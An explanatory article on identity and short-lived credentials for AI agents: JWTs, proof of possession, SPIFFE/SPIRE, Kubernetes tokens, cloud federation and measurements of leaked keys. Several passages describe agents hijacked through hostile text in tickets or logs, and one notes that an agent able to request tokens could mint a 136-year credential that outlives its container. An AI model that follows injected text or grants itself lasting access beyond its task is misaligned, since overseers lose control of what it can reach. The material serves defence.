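# Short-lived credentials and container identities for AI agents

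## Background: how software proves who it is

A short-lived credential is data that a program presents to other systems to prove its identity or permissions, and that expires within minutes or hours. A container identity is a name that a program receives based on evidence about the container it runs in. Cloud operators used both before AI agents, mostly to let internal services call one another. Agents are harder to predict than a typical internal service. A payment service makes the same few calls all day, so an engineer can list them, whereas an agent chooses each call as it runs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment.

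### Twelve minutes of a coding agent

For example, at 09:00 a developer at a software company assigns a coding agent a ticket to fix the date format on the invoice page. The agent starts in a fresh container, reads the ticket, fetches the code, edits two files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a human reviewer can merge into the main code. At 09:12 the company's platform deletes the container and everything in it.

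A container is a process, or small group of processes, that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine, with its own file system and view of the network. It starts from an image, a fixed package of program files. Companies that run thousands of containers use an orchestrator, most often Kubernetes, to start them, assign them to machines and delete them. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, each made up of one or more containers that run together on one machine and share a network address. The coding agent has its own pod.

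Two containers started from the same image are identical when they start. Nothing in the image can distinguish one run from another, so any name or secret unique to one run has to come from outside, after the container starts.

Engineers call any such running program a workload. The architecture draft listed in Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* defines a workload as "software executing for a specific purpose, potentially comprising one or more running instances", so one workload can be forty containers running at once.

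*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a large language model and a set of tools until some condition ends the task, though not everyone accepts that every agent is a workload. In the example, the program in the container sends the model the ticket text and a list of tools. The model returns text that specifies a tool and its inputs, such as a file to open. The program makes the call, adds the result to its next message to the model, and repeats the process. The model usually runs elsewhere, as a service that the agent calls like any other. The credentials therefore belong to the program in the container, while the model's output determines what the program does with them.

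The run connects to at least three outside systems: the ticket tracker, the host of the company's code, and the model provider. Each needs a way to identify the caller.

### Names, proofs and permissions

An identifier is a name, such as `coding-agent`, that anyone can type into a request, so the caller also needs a credential to prove that the identifier belongs to it. Kasselman and colleagues require a "cryptographic binding" between the identifier and the credential, so that the receiver can verify mathematically that the caller controls the identifier.

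Names and credentials also have different lifetimes. Kasselman and colleagues want the identifier to stay stable for as long as the workload's identity exists, because access rules and log entries refer to it. They want the credential to be short-lived, and they require an explicit expiry time. The company might use the name `coding-agent` for years and issue a new fifteen-minute credential under it for every ticket.

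Authentication establishes who the caller is, and authorization determines what that caller may do. When the agent opens its pull request, the code host first authenticates it as `coding-agent` and then applies a rule that `coding-agent` may propose changes to the invoice code but may not merge them. Authentication has to come first because the host can't apply a rule about `coding-agent` until it recognises the caller as `coding-agent`. Pieter Kasselman told fellow engineers in June that identity has to come before any reasoning about authorization, according to the notes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). In practice, one credential often serves both purposes by carrying a name and a list of permissions.

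### What a signed token contains

Suppose the company runs an issuer, a service that checks a workload and signs its credentials. At 09:00 the issuer gives the agent a JSON Web Token, or JWT, a common format for signed tokens. A JWT is a line of text in three parts with dots between them: a header with the signing method, a body, and a signature. The decoded body could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-identity-service",
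  "sub": "coding-agent",
  "aud": "company-code-host",
  "exp": 1791364500,
  "jti": "7f3c9a52"
}
```

The issuer field, `iss`, names the service that signed the token, so the receiver can choose the right public key to check the signature. The subject, `sub`, identifies the workload. The audience, `aud`, names the system that should accept the token; if the agent sends this one to the ticket tracker by mistake, the tracker should refuse it. The expiry, `exp`, is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 09:15 UTC on 7 October 2026. The token ID, `jti`, is different for each token, so it can be used to detect a token that is received twice and to identify a specific token in a log.

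The signature covers the header and the body, so changing a single character makes the check fail. Anyone who obtains the token can still read it, because signing does not encrypt it. The code host verifies the signature, compares the issuer and audience with the values it expects, checks that the current time is within the token's validity period, and only then applies its rules to the subject. It can do all of this without contacting the issuer, which makes tokens quick to check but hard to revoke before they expire.

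Even this small token has two problems. It stays valid for three minutes after its container stops, and its subject, `coding-agent`, doesn't identify the run that started at 09:00 for the invoice ticket. If forty copies of the agent are running at 09:05, their tokens for the code host share a subject, and only the token IDs are sure to differ.

The token is also a bearer token, which means it works for anyone who holds it. If the agent prints it into a build log, a stranger who reads the log at 09:10 has five minutes to open pull requests as `coding-agent`.

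Proof of possession solves that problem by tying the token to a private key that is never sent. The agent's container generates a pair of keys, the issuer writes the public key into the credential, and the agent signs a small new message with the private key for each request. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, is drafting one format for that message, called the Workload Proof Token. Kasselman and colleagues describe it as a short-lived JWT with its own audience, expiry and token ID, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the credential it accompanies. The code host checks the issuer's signature on the credential and the agent's signature on the proof. Someone who has only the text from the log cannot produce a new proof, because they don't have the private key.

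Two programs can also prove their identities at a lower level, when they set up their encrypted connection. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates and prove that they control the matching keys. Many networks put a proxy between an agent and the service it calls. The proxy ends one connection and begins another, so the service sees proof of the proxy's key rather than the agent's. A signed message can still be verified after passing through a proxy, but it is not tied to the connection that carried it, so an eavesdropper may try to resend it. Kasselman and colleagues list short lifetimes, audience limits and checks on unique IDs as the usual defences.

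Neither method helps against an intruder inside the container or an agent misled by hostile text in a ticket, because the intruder or the agent can use the private key to produce valid signatures.

### The case against static API keys

Many agents start out with something much simpler, an API key, which is a long random string that a service gives to a customer and that the customer's programs send with every request. A static key stays the same until somebody changes it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo concede that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running. But Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, engineers' slang for a popular solution that causes more trouble than it saves.

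The obvious problem with keys is that they can be copied. NIST finds that people leave them unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs, where many others can read them. Agents add to the risk because their work consists of reading files, running commands and writing text for other people. If a key is stored in the container's settings, one careless command could copy it into the description of a pull request.

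A key also doesn't identify which caller is using it. If the company gives all forty copies of the coding agent the same key, the code host's log shows all their requests as coming from one account. Requests from a build script that borrowed the key last spring, or from anyone who found the key, would look the same in the log.

The container runs for twelve minutes. The fifteen-minute token is valid for a quarter longer than the job needs, whereas a key that the company forgets for ninety days is valid for 10,800 times as long as the job needs. Someone has to revoke the key by hand, and must first find every program that depends on it or those programs will break, so people put the work off.

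Some services let a customer restrict an API key to certain actions or set an end date, so NIST's claim that API keys give broad access with no way to narrow it is true of many services but not all. A key with both restrictions is much less dangerous, but it still works for whoever holds it and still identifies an account rather than a caller. A stranger can copy either the key or the JWT above from a log, but the JWT does not work after 09:15 and only the code host accepts it.

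### Limiting reach and establishing who acted

The items on that list reflect two concerns. The first is which systems the agent can use, what actions it can take, and for how long. The second is whether anyone can establish afterwards which agent acted, on which task and on whose authority. Short-lived credentials and container identities have to address both, and addressing one does not ensure that the other is addressed.

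The forty agents with near-identical tokens have good limits but poor attribution. They can touch only the invoice code, and each token expires within fifteen minutes, but if one agent slips a backdoor into a pull request, the subject field doesn't help identify which one did it. It is just as easy to build a system with good attribution and poor limits. If every run has its own name and a log of its calls, but can delete any repository in the company, investigators can quickly identify the run that deleted a repository, but only after the code is gone.

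NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords and other personal credentials. The agent then has all of its user's access, and the logs record its actions as the user's.

A list of permissions may also understate what an agent can reach. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorization may still exploit a vulnerability or find an orphaned credential, which works although nobody manages it any more.

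Access control and logging can require different kinds of names. Booth and colleagues ask whether the data that describe an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task. A name that changes with every task makes log entries precise, but access rules need a stable name to refer to. Kasselman's group favors stable names, so each run has to be recorded some other way.

### Where the standards stand

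Two public efforts aim to settle how agents should identify themselves, and neither has finished.

Kasselman and three co-authors published the first version of their draft at the IETF in March 2026. Version -03, dated 6 July, had six authors, from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and its abstract proposed "best practices" rather than "a model". They describe how existing protocols fit together for agents and where pieces are missing, without inventing a new protocol. On 20 July they asked the working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) to adopt the draft. According to the IETF minutes, there were some objections but enough support for the chair to promise a formal call. The IETF's record for the draft, last updated on 9 September, lists it as adopted and replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

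An Internet-Draft is not a standard. It expires after six months, any part of it can change before then, and it carries an IETF notice that it is inappropriate to cite it except as "work in progress". Adoption means that the working group has taken over the text and may rewrite it. The July version sought "Informational" status, a category of IETF publication that sets no standard, and nobody is obliged to follow its capitalised MUSTs.

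The agent draft also builds on four unfinished documents, which cover architecture, identifiers, credentials and proof tokens. In June 2026, IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed them among the group's seven active drafts. In July, the credential and proof-token drafts' editors hoped to finish before the IETF's next meeting, in San Francisco. JWTs, mutual TLS and OAuth 2.0 (the usual way to grant a program limited access to an account) are already finished standards.

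The other effort is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstration systems from commercial products. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. They propose to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents inside enterprises, with software development as one possible case, and they exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. The project would produce a voluntary practice guide describing one working setup.

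The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract of a talk due on 10 November. He calls the project "planned". On its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre still calls it "potential" and still invites comments, though it has released a summary of those it received. (The "SI" is for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses where the concept paper had "AI".)

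Companies that run agents today have to make do with tools that already work, such as SPIFFE, a workload identity framework that Kasselman and colleagues describe as widely deployed and operationally mature, and the tokens that Kubernetes issues to its pods.

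## How a container receives an identity

The coding agent's container starts at 09:00 with no secret of its own. Before the company's issuer can send it one, the issuer has to establish that the program asking is the coding agent, and programs usually prove their identity with a secret. Engineers call this the bootstrapping problem. Putting a password in the image doesn't solve it, because everyone who can download the image gets the password. A deployment script could pass the password in at startup, but then the script needs a credential for the company's password store, and somebody has to supply that too.

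An issuer can identify a container that presents nothing itself by checking evidence from the systems that run it. This is called attestation. The operating system's kernel started the container's processes and keeps a record of each. Kubernetes picked the machine and the image. The cloud provider runs the machine and can confirm which one it is.

People call the result a container-scoped identity. The phrase accurately describes the evidence, which concerns one container on one machine, but often not the name on the credential, which may cover thousands of containers.

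### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open specifications for workload names and the credentials that prove them. A name, called a SPIFFE ID, looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/coding-agent`. Here `company.example` is the trust domain, which covers everything one issuer signs for, and the company chooses the rest. A credential that carries a SPIFFE ID is called a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID).

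SPIRE is one implementation of these specifications. It consists of a central server, which signs the credentials, and a helper program on every machine. The helper is officially called the SPIRE Agent, but "node agent" is less confusing because the program has nothing to do with AI (a node is a machine in a cluster).

An engineer first writes a registration entry on the server. For the coding agent it might look like this:

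```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://company.example/coding-agent
Parent ID:  spiffe://company.example/build-machines
Selectors:  k8s:ns:agents
            k8s:sa:coding-agent
```

Selectors are conditions a process must meet before it can have the name. This process must run in the `agents` namespace (a named section of the cluster) under the Kubernetes account `coding-agent`. The parent is the machine, or group of machines, where the entry applies.

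SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows one credential from start to finish on a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Node attestation begins when the node agent starts. The agent fetches an identity document for the machine from AWS and sends it to the SPIRE server over an encrypted connection. An administrator has already given the agent a small bundle of certificates, which it uses to verify the server's identity. The server checks with AWS that the document is valid. It can also look up other facts about the machine, such as its tags, and use them as selectors. To complete the attestation, the server issues the node agent its own SVID.

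Other machines need different kinds of evidence. Google's and Microsoft's clouds have equivalents of the AWS document, and a company's own server can prove that it controls a private key in a security chip. If no platform can identify the machine, an administrator can install the node agent with a join token, which is a single-use password. On a Kubernetes cluster, the evidence is a token that Kubernetes issued to the node agent. SPIRE dropped an older version of this method in release 1.12.0, according to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*. The current version uses the short-lived tokens that Kubernetes can give to any pod.

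Next, the server sends the node agent every registration entry that applies to its machine. An entry applies if it names the machine as its parent, matches the machine's selectors, or descends from another entry that applies. The node agent generates private keys, asks the server to sign the matching certificates, and caches the results. It may do all this before the coding agent's container exists.

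At 09:00 the program in the container opens a local socket, a channel within the machine, and requests its identity. The request contains no credential, so the node agent identifies the program through a process called workload attestation. According to Evertrust, a vendor of certificate software, the node agent gets the caller's process number and user ID from the kernel rather than relying on the caller to report them. It then queries the kubelet, the program through which Kubernetes manages each machine, to find which pod contains that process. It uses the result to build a list of selectors: the namespace, the service account, and perhaps the digest of the container image. The node agent gives the program the cached SVID if the list includes everything that a registration entry requires, and returns no identity if no entry matches.

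Nobody had to put a secret in the container's image or settings. However, the company has to trust the kernel, kubelet, node agent and cloud provider, because false information from any of them could give another program the coding agent's identity.

An SVID comes in one of three formats, which SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* compares:

| Format | Contents | What the caller must show | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
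| X.509-SVID | A certificate with the SPIFFE ID and a public key | Control of the private key, once per TLS connection | Minutes to hours |
| JWT-SVID | A signed token with the SPIFFE ID, an audience and an expiry | Only the token | Seconds to a few minutes |
| WIT-SVID | A signed token with the SPIFFE ID, a public key and an expiry, but no audience | Control of the private key, for each request | Minutes to hours |

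X.509 certificates are the most mature of the three, and nearly every programming language has libraries for them. The JWT-SVID is a bearer token, so its recommended lifetime is very short. It suits services that can check only ordinary signed tokens. The WIT-SVID is SPIFFE's version of the Workload Identity Token, the credential used with the IETF's proof tokens. SPIFFE still classes it as "incubating". It omits the audience because the proof sent with each request should contain it. The specification forbids callers from sending a WIT-SVID in the usual HTTP header for bearer tokens, because a service might accept it there without requiring the proof.

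The IETF draft *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (June 2026) describes how a program could present any of the three to an OAuth server instead of a stored client password. The agent could then access an outside service without holding a permanent secret for it.

### Tokens from Kubernetes

Many companies run Kubernetes without SPIRE, and their pods still receive an identity. Every pod runs under a service account, which is an account for programs rather than people. If the pod's definition doesn't specify one, Kubernetes assigns the `default` account in the pod's namespace.

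Kubernetes used to store a permanent token for each service account and copy it into the account's pods. *KEP-1205* (2019), the enhancement proposal that replaced this scheme, lists its problems. The token had no audience, so any service that received it could use it to impersonate the pod elsewhere. It had no expiry, so a stolen copy worked for as long as the account existed. It was also stored as a secret in the cluster, so any component with permission to read the account's secrets could take it. The replacement, bound service account tokens, became the standard in version 1.22.

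The steps are simpler than SPIRE's because Kubernetes already has most of the evidence. After Kubernetes assigns the coding agent's pod to a machine, the kubelet on that machine requests a token from the API server, the central service through which everything in the cluster passes. The request specifies a service account, an audience, a lifetime and a pod. The API server lets a kubelet request only tokens bound to pods on its own machine. It signs and returns the token, and the kubelet writes it to a file that the pod's containers can read.

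The token that every pod gets by default has the API server itself as its audience. An engineer can add others to the pod's definition. A token meant for AWS, with a lifetime of one hour, might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://cluster.company.example",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:agents:coding-agent",
  "aud": ["sts.amazonaws.com"],
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "jti": "aed34954...",
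  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "agents",
    "serviceaccount": {"name": "coding-agent", "uid": "14ee3fa4..."},
    "pod": {"name": "coding-agent-x7k2p", "uid": "5e0bd49b..."},
    "node": {"name": "machine-12", "uid": "646e7c5e..."}
  }
}
```

The issue time, `iat`, is 09:00, and the token expires at 10:00. The subject is the service account, as in older tokens. The block at the end makes this a bound token. It identifies the pod by name and by UID, a random number that Kubernetes gives each object it creates. A later pod could have the same name but not the same UID.

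These are still bearer tokens. In August, Kubernetes (2026) announced that Pod Certificates, an alternative to bearer tokens, had become generally available in version 1.37. The kubelet generates a private key for the pod, requests a matching certificate from a separate program called the signer, and writes both into the container's file system. Kubernetes doesn't include a signer yet, so a company has to install somebody else's or write its own. Any signer later built into Kubernetes will issue certificates that last at most 24 hours, while other signers may issue them for up to 91 days. Kubernetes expects two signers, including one that issues SPIFFE certificates.

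### One hour or one year

According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, a pod's token lasts one hour by default. The pod's definition can request a different lifetime of at least ten minutes.

A Kubernetes token requested for about an hour can last a year. When Kubernetes introduced bound tokens, many existing programs read their token file only once, at startup, so they would have failed an hour later. To keep these programs working, Kubernetes requests the default token with a lifetime of 3,607 seconds, a number nobody would pick by accident. When the API server receives a request for that lifetime, it issues a token that lasts a year and adds a field called `warnafter` with the time the token was supposed to expire. Administrators can then search their logs for programs that still use a token after its `warnafter` time, and fix those programs.

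The forum post *kubernetes projected service account token expiry time issue* shows the contents of one of these tokens from September 2021. Its `warnafter` time was 3,607 seconds after its issue time, and its expiry was exactly 365 days after. The engineer who posted it had set the cluster's maximum token lifetime to 24 hours, but the setting had no effect.

Kubernetes' *kube apiserver* reference for version 1.35 still lists `--service-account-extend-token-expiration` as on by default and says that it overrides the maximum token lifetime. In a published security check, Tenable tells administrators to turn it off, because someone who steals a token could otherwise use it for a long time.

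The extension to a year matters less for the coding agent than for pods that run for months. It affects only the token that Kubernetes adds automatically, whose audience is the API server, and the API server stops accepting that token soon after the pod is gone. A token that an engineer requests for AWS with a one-hour lifetime still expires in an hour. In a pod that runs for months, a copy of the automatic token made in March may still work in November, although the kubelet has replaced the file thousands of times since.

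A person or program with the right permission can also request a token directly, and the API doesn't require that token to be bound to a pod. In OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes product, the default maximum token lifetime is 2^32 seconds, or about 136 years, according to the company's feature request *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*. Administrators can't list these tokens, because the cluster keeps no copy of them. An agent with this permission could issue itself a credential that stays valid long after its container is gone.

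### After the pod is gone

At 09:12 the platform deletes the coding agent's pod. What happens to its tokens depends on who checks them.

When the API server receives a bound token, it looks up the pod in the cluster's database by name and UID. If the pod no longer exists, or if a new pod has taken its name, the server rejects the token. If the pod is still being deleted, the server starts rejecting the token 60 seconds after the deletion time on the pod's record. Kubernetes offers no other way to cancel such a token, so an administrator who suspects a leak has to delete the pod.

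A service outside the cluster usually checks the token offline, as the code host did, with public keys that it downloads from the cluster. Those checks still succeed at 09:30, because deleting the pod changed a record in the cluster's database but did not change the token. The signature is still valid, and the expiry is still 10:00. The service would therefore accept the token for 48 minutes after the pod was deleted. Ten-minute tokens would shorten that gap to at most ten minutes.

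A service that needs to be sure a token's pod still exists can send the token to the API server's TokenReview function. But then the service needs a network route to the cluster and permission to call TokenReview, and it stops accepting tokens whenever the API server is down.

A service that receives a SPIFFE certificate checks its signature and dates, but the WIT-SVID specification defines no way to tell receivers that an issuer has withdrawn a credential.

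### Exchanging the token for cloud access

Suppose the coding agent's tests need sample invoices from a storage bucket on AWS. Workload identity federation lets the container reach the bucket without a stored AWS key, which would have all the problems of static keys. The cloud provider accepts a token from the cluster and issues its own temporary credential in exchange. According to Kubernetes, pods use service account tokens to log in to all the largest cloud providers.

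One method on AWS is IAM Roles for Service Accounts. To set it up, the company's platform team registers the cluster as an identity provider so that AWS can find the cluster's public keys. The team then creates a role, a set of permissions that a caller can take on temporarily, and gives it read access to the bucket. The role's trust policy requires the caller to present a token from this cluster with the subject `system:serviceaccount:agents:coding-agent` and the audience `sts.amazonaws.com`.

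When the agent first needs the bucket, the AWS library in its container reads the token from its file and sends it to AWS's Security Token Service. The service checks the token's signature and expiry and compares its issuer, subject and audience with the trust policy. It then returns a temporary access key, a secret key and a session token, which work for one hour by default. The library uses these to sign its requests to the bucket.

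Microsoft and Google follow the same pattern. On Azure, the program sends the Kubernetes token to Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, in place of an application password, and receives an access token. Google's token service exchanges the Kubernetes token for a Google access token. On Google's Kubernetes service, a helper on each machine handles this exchange, so the program only needs to request a token from a local address.

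Cloud providers differ in where a company records what each service account may access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists a role's trust policy or a separate "Pod Identity association" on AWS, a federated credential in Entra, and a policy binding in Google's access system. The location determines which team controls what the agent can access in the cloud.

The AWS credentials also have their own lifetime, which starts at the exchange, and deleting the pod does not revoke them. If the coding agent exchanges its token at 09:11, the credentials last until 10:11, almost an hour after the pod's deletion. Because AWS checks the Kubernetes token offline, anyone with a copy of it could make the same exchange at 09:59 and have access until 10:59.

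The trust policy above also doesn't check the pod's name or UID. The cluster includes both in the token, but AWS grants access based on the service account alone.

### What the name distinguishes

Suppose forty copies of the coding agent are running, ten on each of four machines, and all match the registration entry above. They share the SPIFFE ID `spiffe://company.example/coding-agent`. Copies on the same machine may also share a certificate and private key, because each node agent fetched a certificate for the entry in advance and can hand the same pair to every matching process. The forty copies could then have four credentials between them. The WIT-SVID specification explicitly allows this sharing, and allows copies on one machine to share a token ID too. It warns implementers to consider how sharing affects the link between a credential and a specific instance.

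The SPIFFE ID identifies a class of containers rather than a single instance, so it distinguishes the coding agent from the payment service but not one run from another. Proof of possession doesn't change that, because when containers share a key, any of them could have produced the proof.

A company can register each run separately. A sample entry in documentation from Grey Matter, a vendor of networking software, has a selector that matches only one pod, `control-api-0`. But the entry's SPIFFE ID ends in `control-api`, so receivers still see the name of the service. To identify an instance, the ID itself must include something like a run number. The company then has to create an entry for each twelve-minute job, get it to the right machine before the program requests its identity, and remove it afterwards. Access rules written for `coding-agent` also have to accept every name that begins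 with `coding-agent`.

Kubernetes tokens do better here because, even if the forty pods run under one service account, their tokens have the same subject but different pod UIDs. A service that sends a token to TokenReview gets back the pod's name, the pod's UID and the token ID, and can record them. However, Kubernetes normally grants permissions to the service account, so anything the company allows for one difficult ticket is allowed for all forty pods. The `default` account is worse, since unrelated programs in a namespace can end up under it and share a subject.

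If the coding agent's pod also includes a container that forwards logs, Kubernetes places the same token in both containers by default. The token has no field for the container, so the code host can't distinguish a pull request opened by the agent from one opened by the log forwarder. An engineer can turn off the automatic token, as Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains, and then mount one only in the container that needs it. SPIRE can give the two containers different SPIFFE IDs even though they share a pod, because its selectors can include the image digest.

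Neither system checks why a process made a call. When the coding agent runs the project's tests, the tests load dozens of packages written by strangers, and any of that code can normally read the token file or open the SPIRE socket and so obtain the agent's identity. This gap is modest for a payment service, which runs the code its engineers shipped, but larger for an agent, whose ordinary work includes running code that nobody at the company has read.

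If an intruder controls the whole machine, the identities on it no longer distinguish one container from another. Through the kernel or the node agent, the intruder can fake the evidence used in workload attestation, or skip attestation and copy the cached keys. The intruder can also use the kubelet to read the token files of every pod on the machine and request new tokens.

Both systems limit the damage an intruder on one machine can do to others. The API server refuses a kubelet's request for a pod that runs on another machine, and the same rule applies to Pod Certificates. The SPIRE server sends a node agent only the entries for its machine, but one entry can cover many machines. The coding agent's entry has a group, `build-machines`, as its parent, so every machine in the group can obtain the coding agent's certificate, even if it isn't running the coding agent. In a group of fifty, an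 intruder could get the certificate from any machine, whereas the kubelet rule would require a machine where the coding agent is running.

An attacker can also copy a token from one machine and use it from another. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* added the machine's name and UID to pod tokens partly for this reason. A service that can independently identify the calling machine can compare it with the machine named in the token and reject a mismatch. The API server doesn't make this comparison when it checks a pod's token, so the fields help only services built to use them.

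### Advice for agents on Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper is about agents that help run Kubernetes clusters, for example by reading logs and restarting failed services. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, through hostile text in a log line or a ticket, and considers what the surrounding infrastructure can still prevent.

Podala Narasimha recommends giving every agent its own service account and never using the `default` one. Tokens should be short-lived and have a specific audience, cloud access should use federation rather than static keys, and SPIFFE or SPIRE can provide identity across several clusters. An agent shouldn't have permission to request service account tokens, which would prevent it from obtaining the 136-year token. The platform team should control the link between service accounts and cloud roles, so that an agent with write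 access to its own namespace can't widen its cloud permissions by editing a label there. With the AWS method above, editing the label wouldn't be enough by itself because the role's trust policy must also accept the service account, but a loosely written policy might accept it.

The paper's most useful recommendation for a coding agent is to run generated code in a separate sandbox with no service account token, and to add a monitor that kills any process there that tries to open the token's usual location. For the invoice ticket, the program that talks to the model would keep its identity in one pod and the tests would run in another pod without one, so a malicious package in the tests would have no token to read.

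The advice is less clear about instances. The paper recommends limiting an agent's powers by task, not by product, but its reference design gives one service account to the agent that plans actions and another to the agent that reads untrusted text. Forty copies of the planner would share an account and its permissions, and the design relies on a separate policy check on each tool call to tell their tasks apart.

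The paper didn't test any of this. It includes sample configurations, the author's own assessment of which controls address which threats, and four attacks analysed theoretically, with no measured success rates and no red-team exercise. By that assessment, identity is a primary defence against agents that misuse their own broad permissions on someone else's behalf and against actions that nobody can trace, but only a supporting defence against prompt injection. The individual mechanisms are established, and much of the advice would be sensible for any workload, but nobody knows how well the mechanisms work together against a hijacked agent. Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the upper layers of defence one at a time to see whether the layer below stops the attack alone, which would help to answer that question.

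## What expiry limits and what it does not

If the coding agent leaks its fifteen-minute token, the token soon stops working, even if the company never notices the leak. A leaked static key works until somebody cancels it, and surveys of leaked keys suggest that often nobody does.

### Leaked keys that still work

GitGuardian, which sells software that searches code for secrets, publishes a yearly report on the secrets it finds in public code on GitHub. In January 2026 it retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian puts the share at 77% for credentials from 2025.

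GitGuardian's best-known number, 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes to code) in 2025, is weaker evidence. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that the previous year's count was a vendor's measurement, not a census. The total depends on what the detectors cover and what the vendor defines as a secret. Finding a key also doesn't show that it worked or that anyone exploited it. The retest avoids part of this problem because GitGuardian tried the keys.

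Coding agents add to the supply of leaked secrets. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of public commits co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It also reports that the gap had closed by December and that a person remained in control of each commit. The company found another 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to tools, and 2,117 of them worked at the time.

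Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) gives an even higher survival rate. The company retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys on 10 August 2026, and 88% still worked. The median age of the 2,903 keys it could date was about five years, as Techzine reports. Truffle Security sells secret scanning and published the study to coincide with a product launch.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), academic researchers without a product to sell, found the same pattern on a smaller scale in *Keys on Doormats*. They searched about ten million websites for keys to 14 services and confirmed that 1,748 worked by making harmless calls with them. Older copies of the same pages showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. The researchers then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys on the affected pages had halved, but working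 keys had fallen only from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without cancelling it, which doesn't stop anyone who had already copied it from using it.

All these studies count keys that still work when somebody tests them. A fifteen-minute token would almost never appear in the results, because it would expire before the researchers tested it. So the studies are good evidence that people fail to cancel keys, but they can't show how much damage a thief can do with a token that expires in minutes.

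### The argument for short lifetimes

In their draft on agent authentication, Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as "an alternative to explicit revocation mechanisms". Revocation means cancelling a credential before its expiry. If the credential will soon be useless anyway, the company may not need a way to cancel it. That argument has four premises:

1. A thief uses the credential some time after stealing it.
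2. The thief can't obtain a fresh one.
3. Every service that checks the credential enforces its expiry.
4. A thief can do little harm before it expires.

A simple model illustrates how much the protection expiry gives depends on how quickly the thief acts. Its assumptions are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has fitted it to real thefts.

Suppose a thief steals a credential at a uniformly random moment in its lifetime T and first uses it after a delay L, where L is shorter than T. The credential still works if more than L remained when it was stolen, which has probability 1 − L/T.

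When it does still work, the thief has between zero and T − L to use it, or (T − L)/2 on average. Multiplying by the probability that it works gives the average usable time over all thefts, including those where the thief was too late:

```
average usable time = (1 − L/T) × (T − L)/2 = (T − L)² / 2T
```

| Lifetime | Delay before first use | Chance it still works | Average usable time |
|---|---|---|---|
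| 24 hours | 10 minutes | 99% | 710 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 83% | 21 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 97% | 2.3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0% | None |

If a thief needs ten minutes to start using a stolen token, cutting its lifetime from a day to an hour barely changes how often the theft succeeds, but it cuts the average usable time by a factor of 34. A five-minute token would expire before that thief could use it. A thief who needs only ten seconds can nearly always use a five-minute token, and the average usable time of 2.3 minutes is enough for about 700 calls at five per second.

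When the thief's delay is much shorter than the credential's lifetime, the thief can use the credential for about half its lifetime on average. Halving the lifetime then roughly halves the thief's time. Only a lifetime shorter than the delay shuts the thief out completely.

Assuming that theft happens at a random moment overstates how much expiry helps. Programs usually renew a credential before it runs out, so a thief seldom finds one with only seconds left. A thief who can cause a new credential to be issued gets nearly its full lifetime, which would be 4 minutes and 50 seconds for the five-minute token and ten-second delay.

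The model also assumes that every minute of access is equally harmful and that the thief gets only one credential. Neither assumption is realistic for an agent, for reasons given below.

### How quickly thieves act

To measure how long thieves take to use a stolen credential, researchers leave working credentials as decoys where thieves will find them and set an alarm that goes off on first use. When a credential leaks to a public website, the delay includes the time until somebody finds it, but when a thief takes it directly from a server, the delay is only the time between theft and use.

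The shortest delays between a credential's issue and its attempted misuse come from decoy servers. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes servers whose fake configuration files supplied temporary AWS credentials. Twice, in August and September, a thief took a credential and tried to use it on Amazon's service for AI models ten seconds after it was issued.

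CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a similar five-day experiment in May. In six cases, the first use came roughly 30 to 105 seconds after the theft. In one of these, one machine took the credential and another, running different software, used it within 48 seconds, so a human was very unlikely to be involved. A seventh case took 37 minutes, perhaps because the credential waited in a queue.

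These samples are small, and each came from a few decoys built to attract automated scanners, so they show how quickly some thieves already act but not how quickly a typical thief does.

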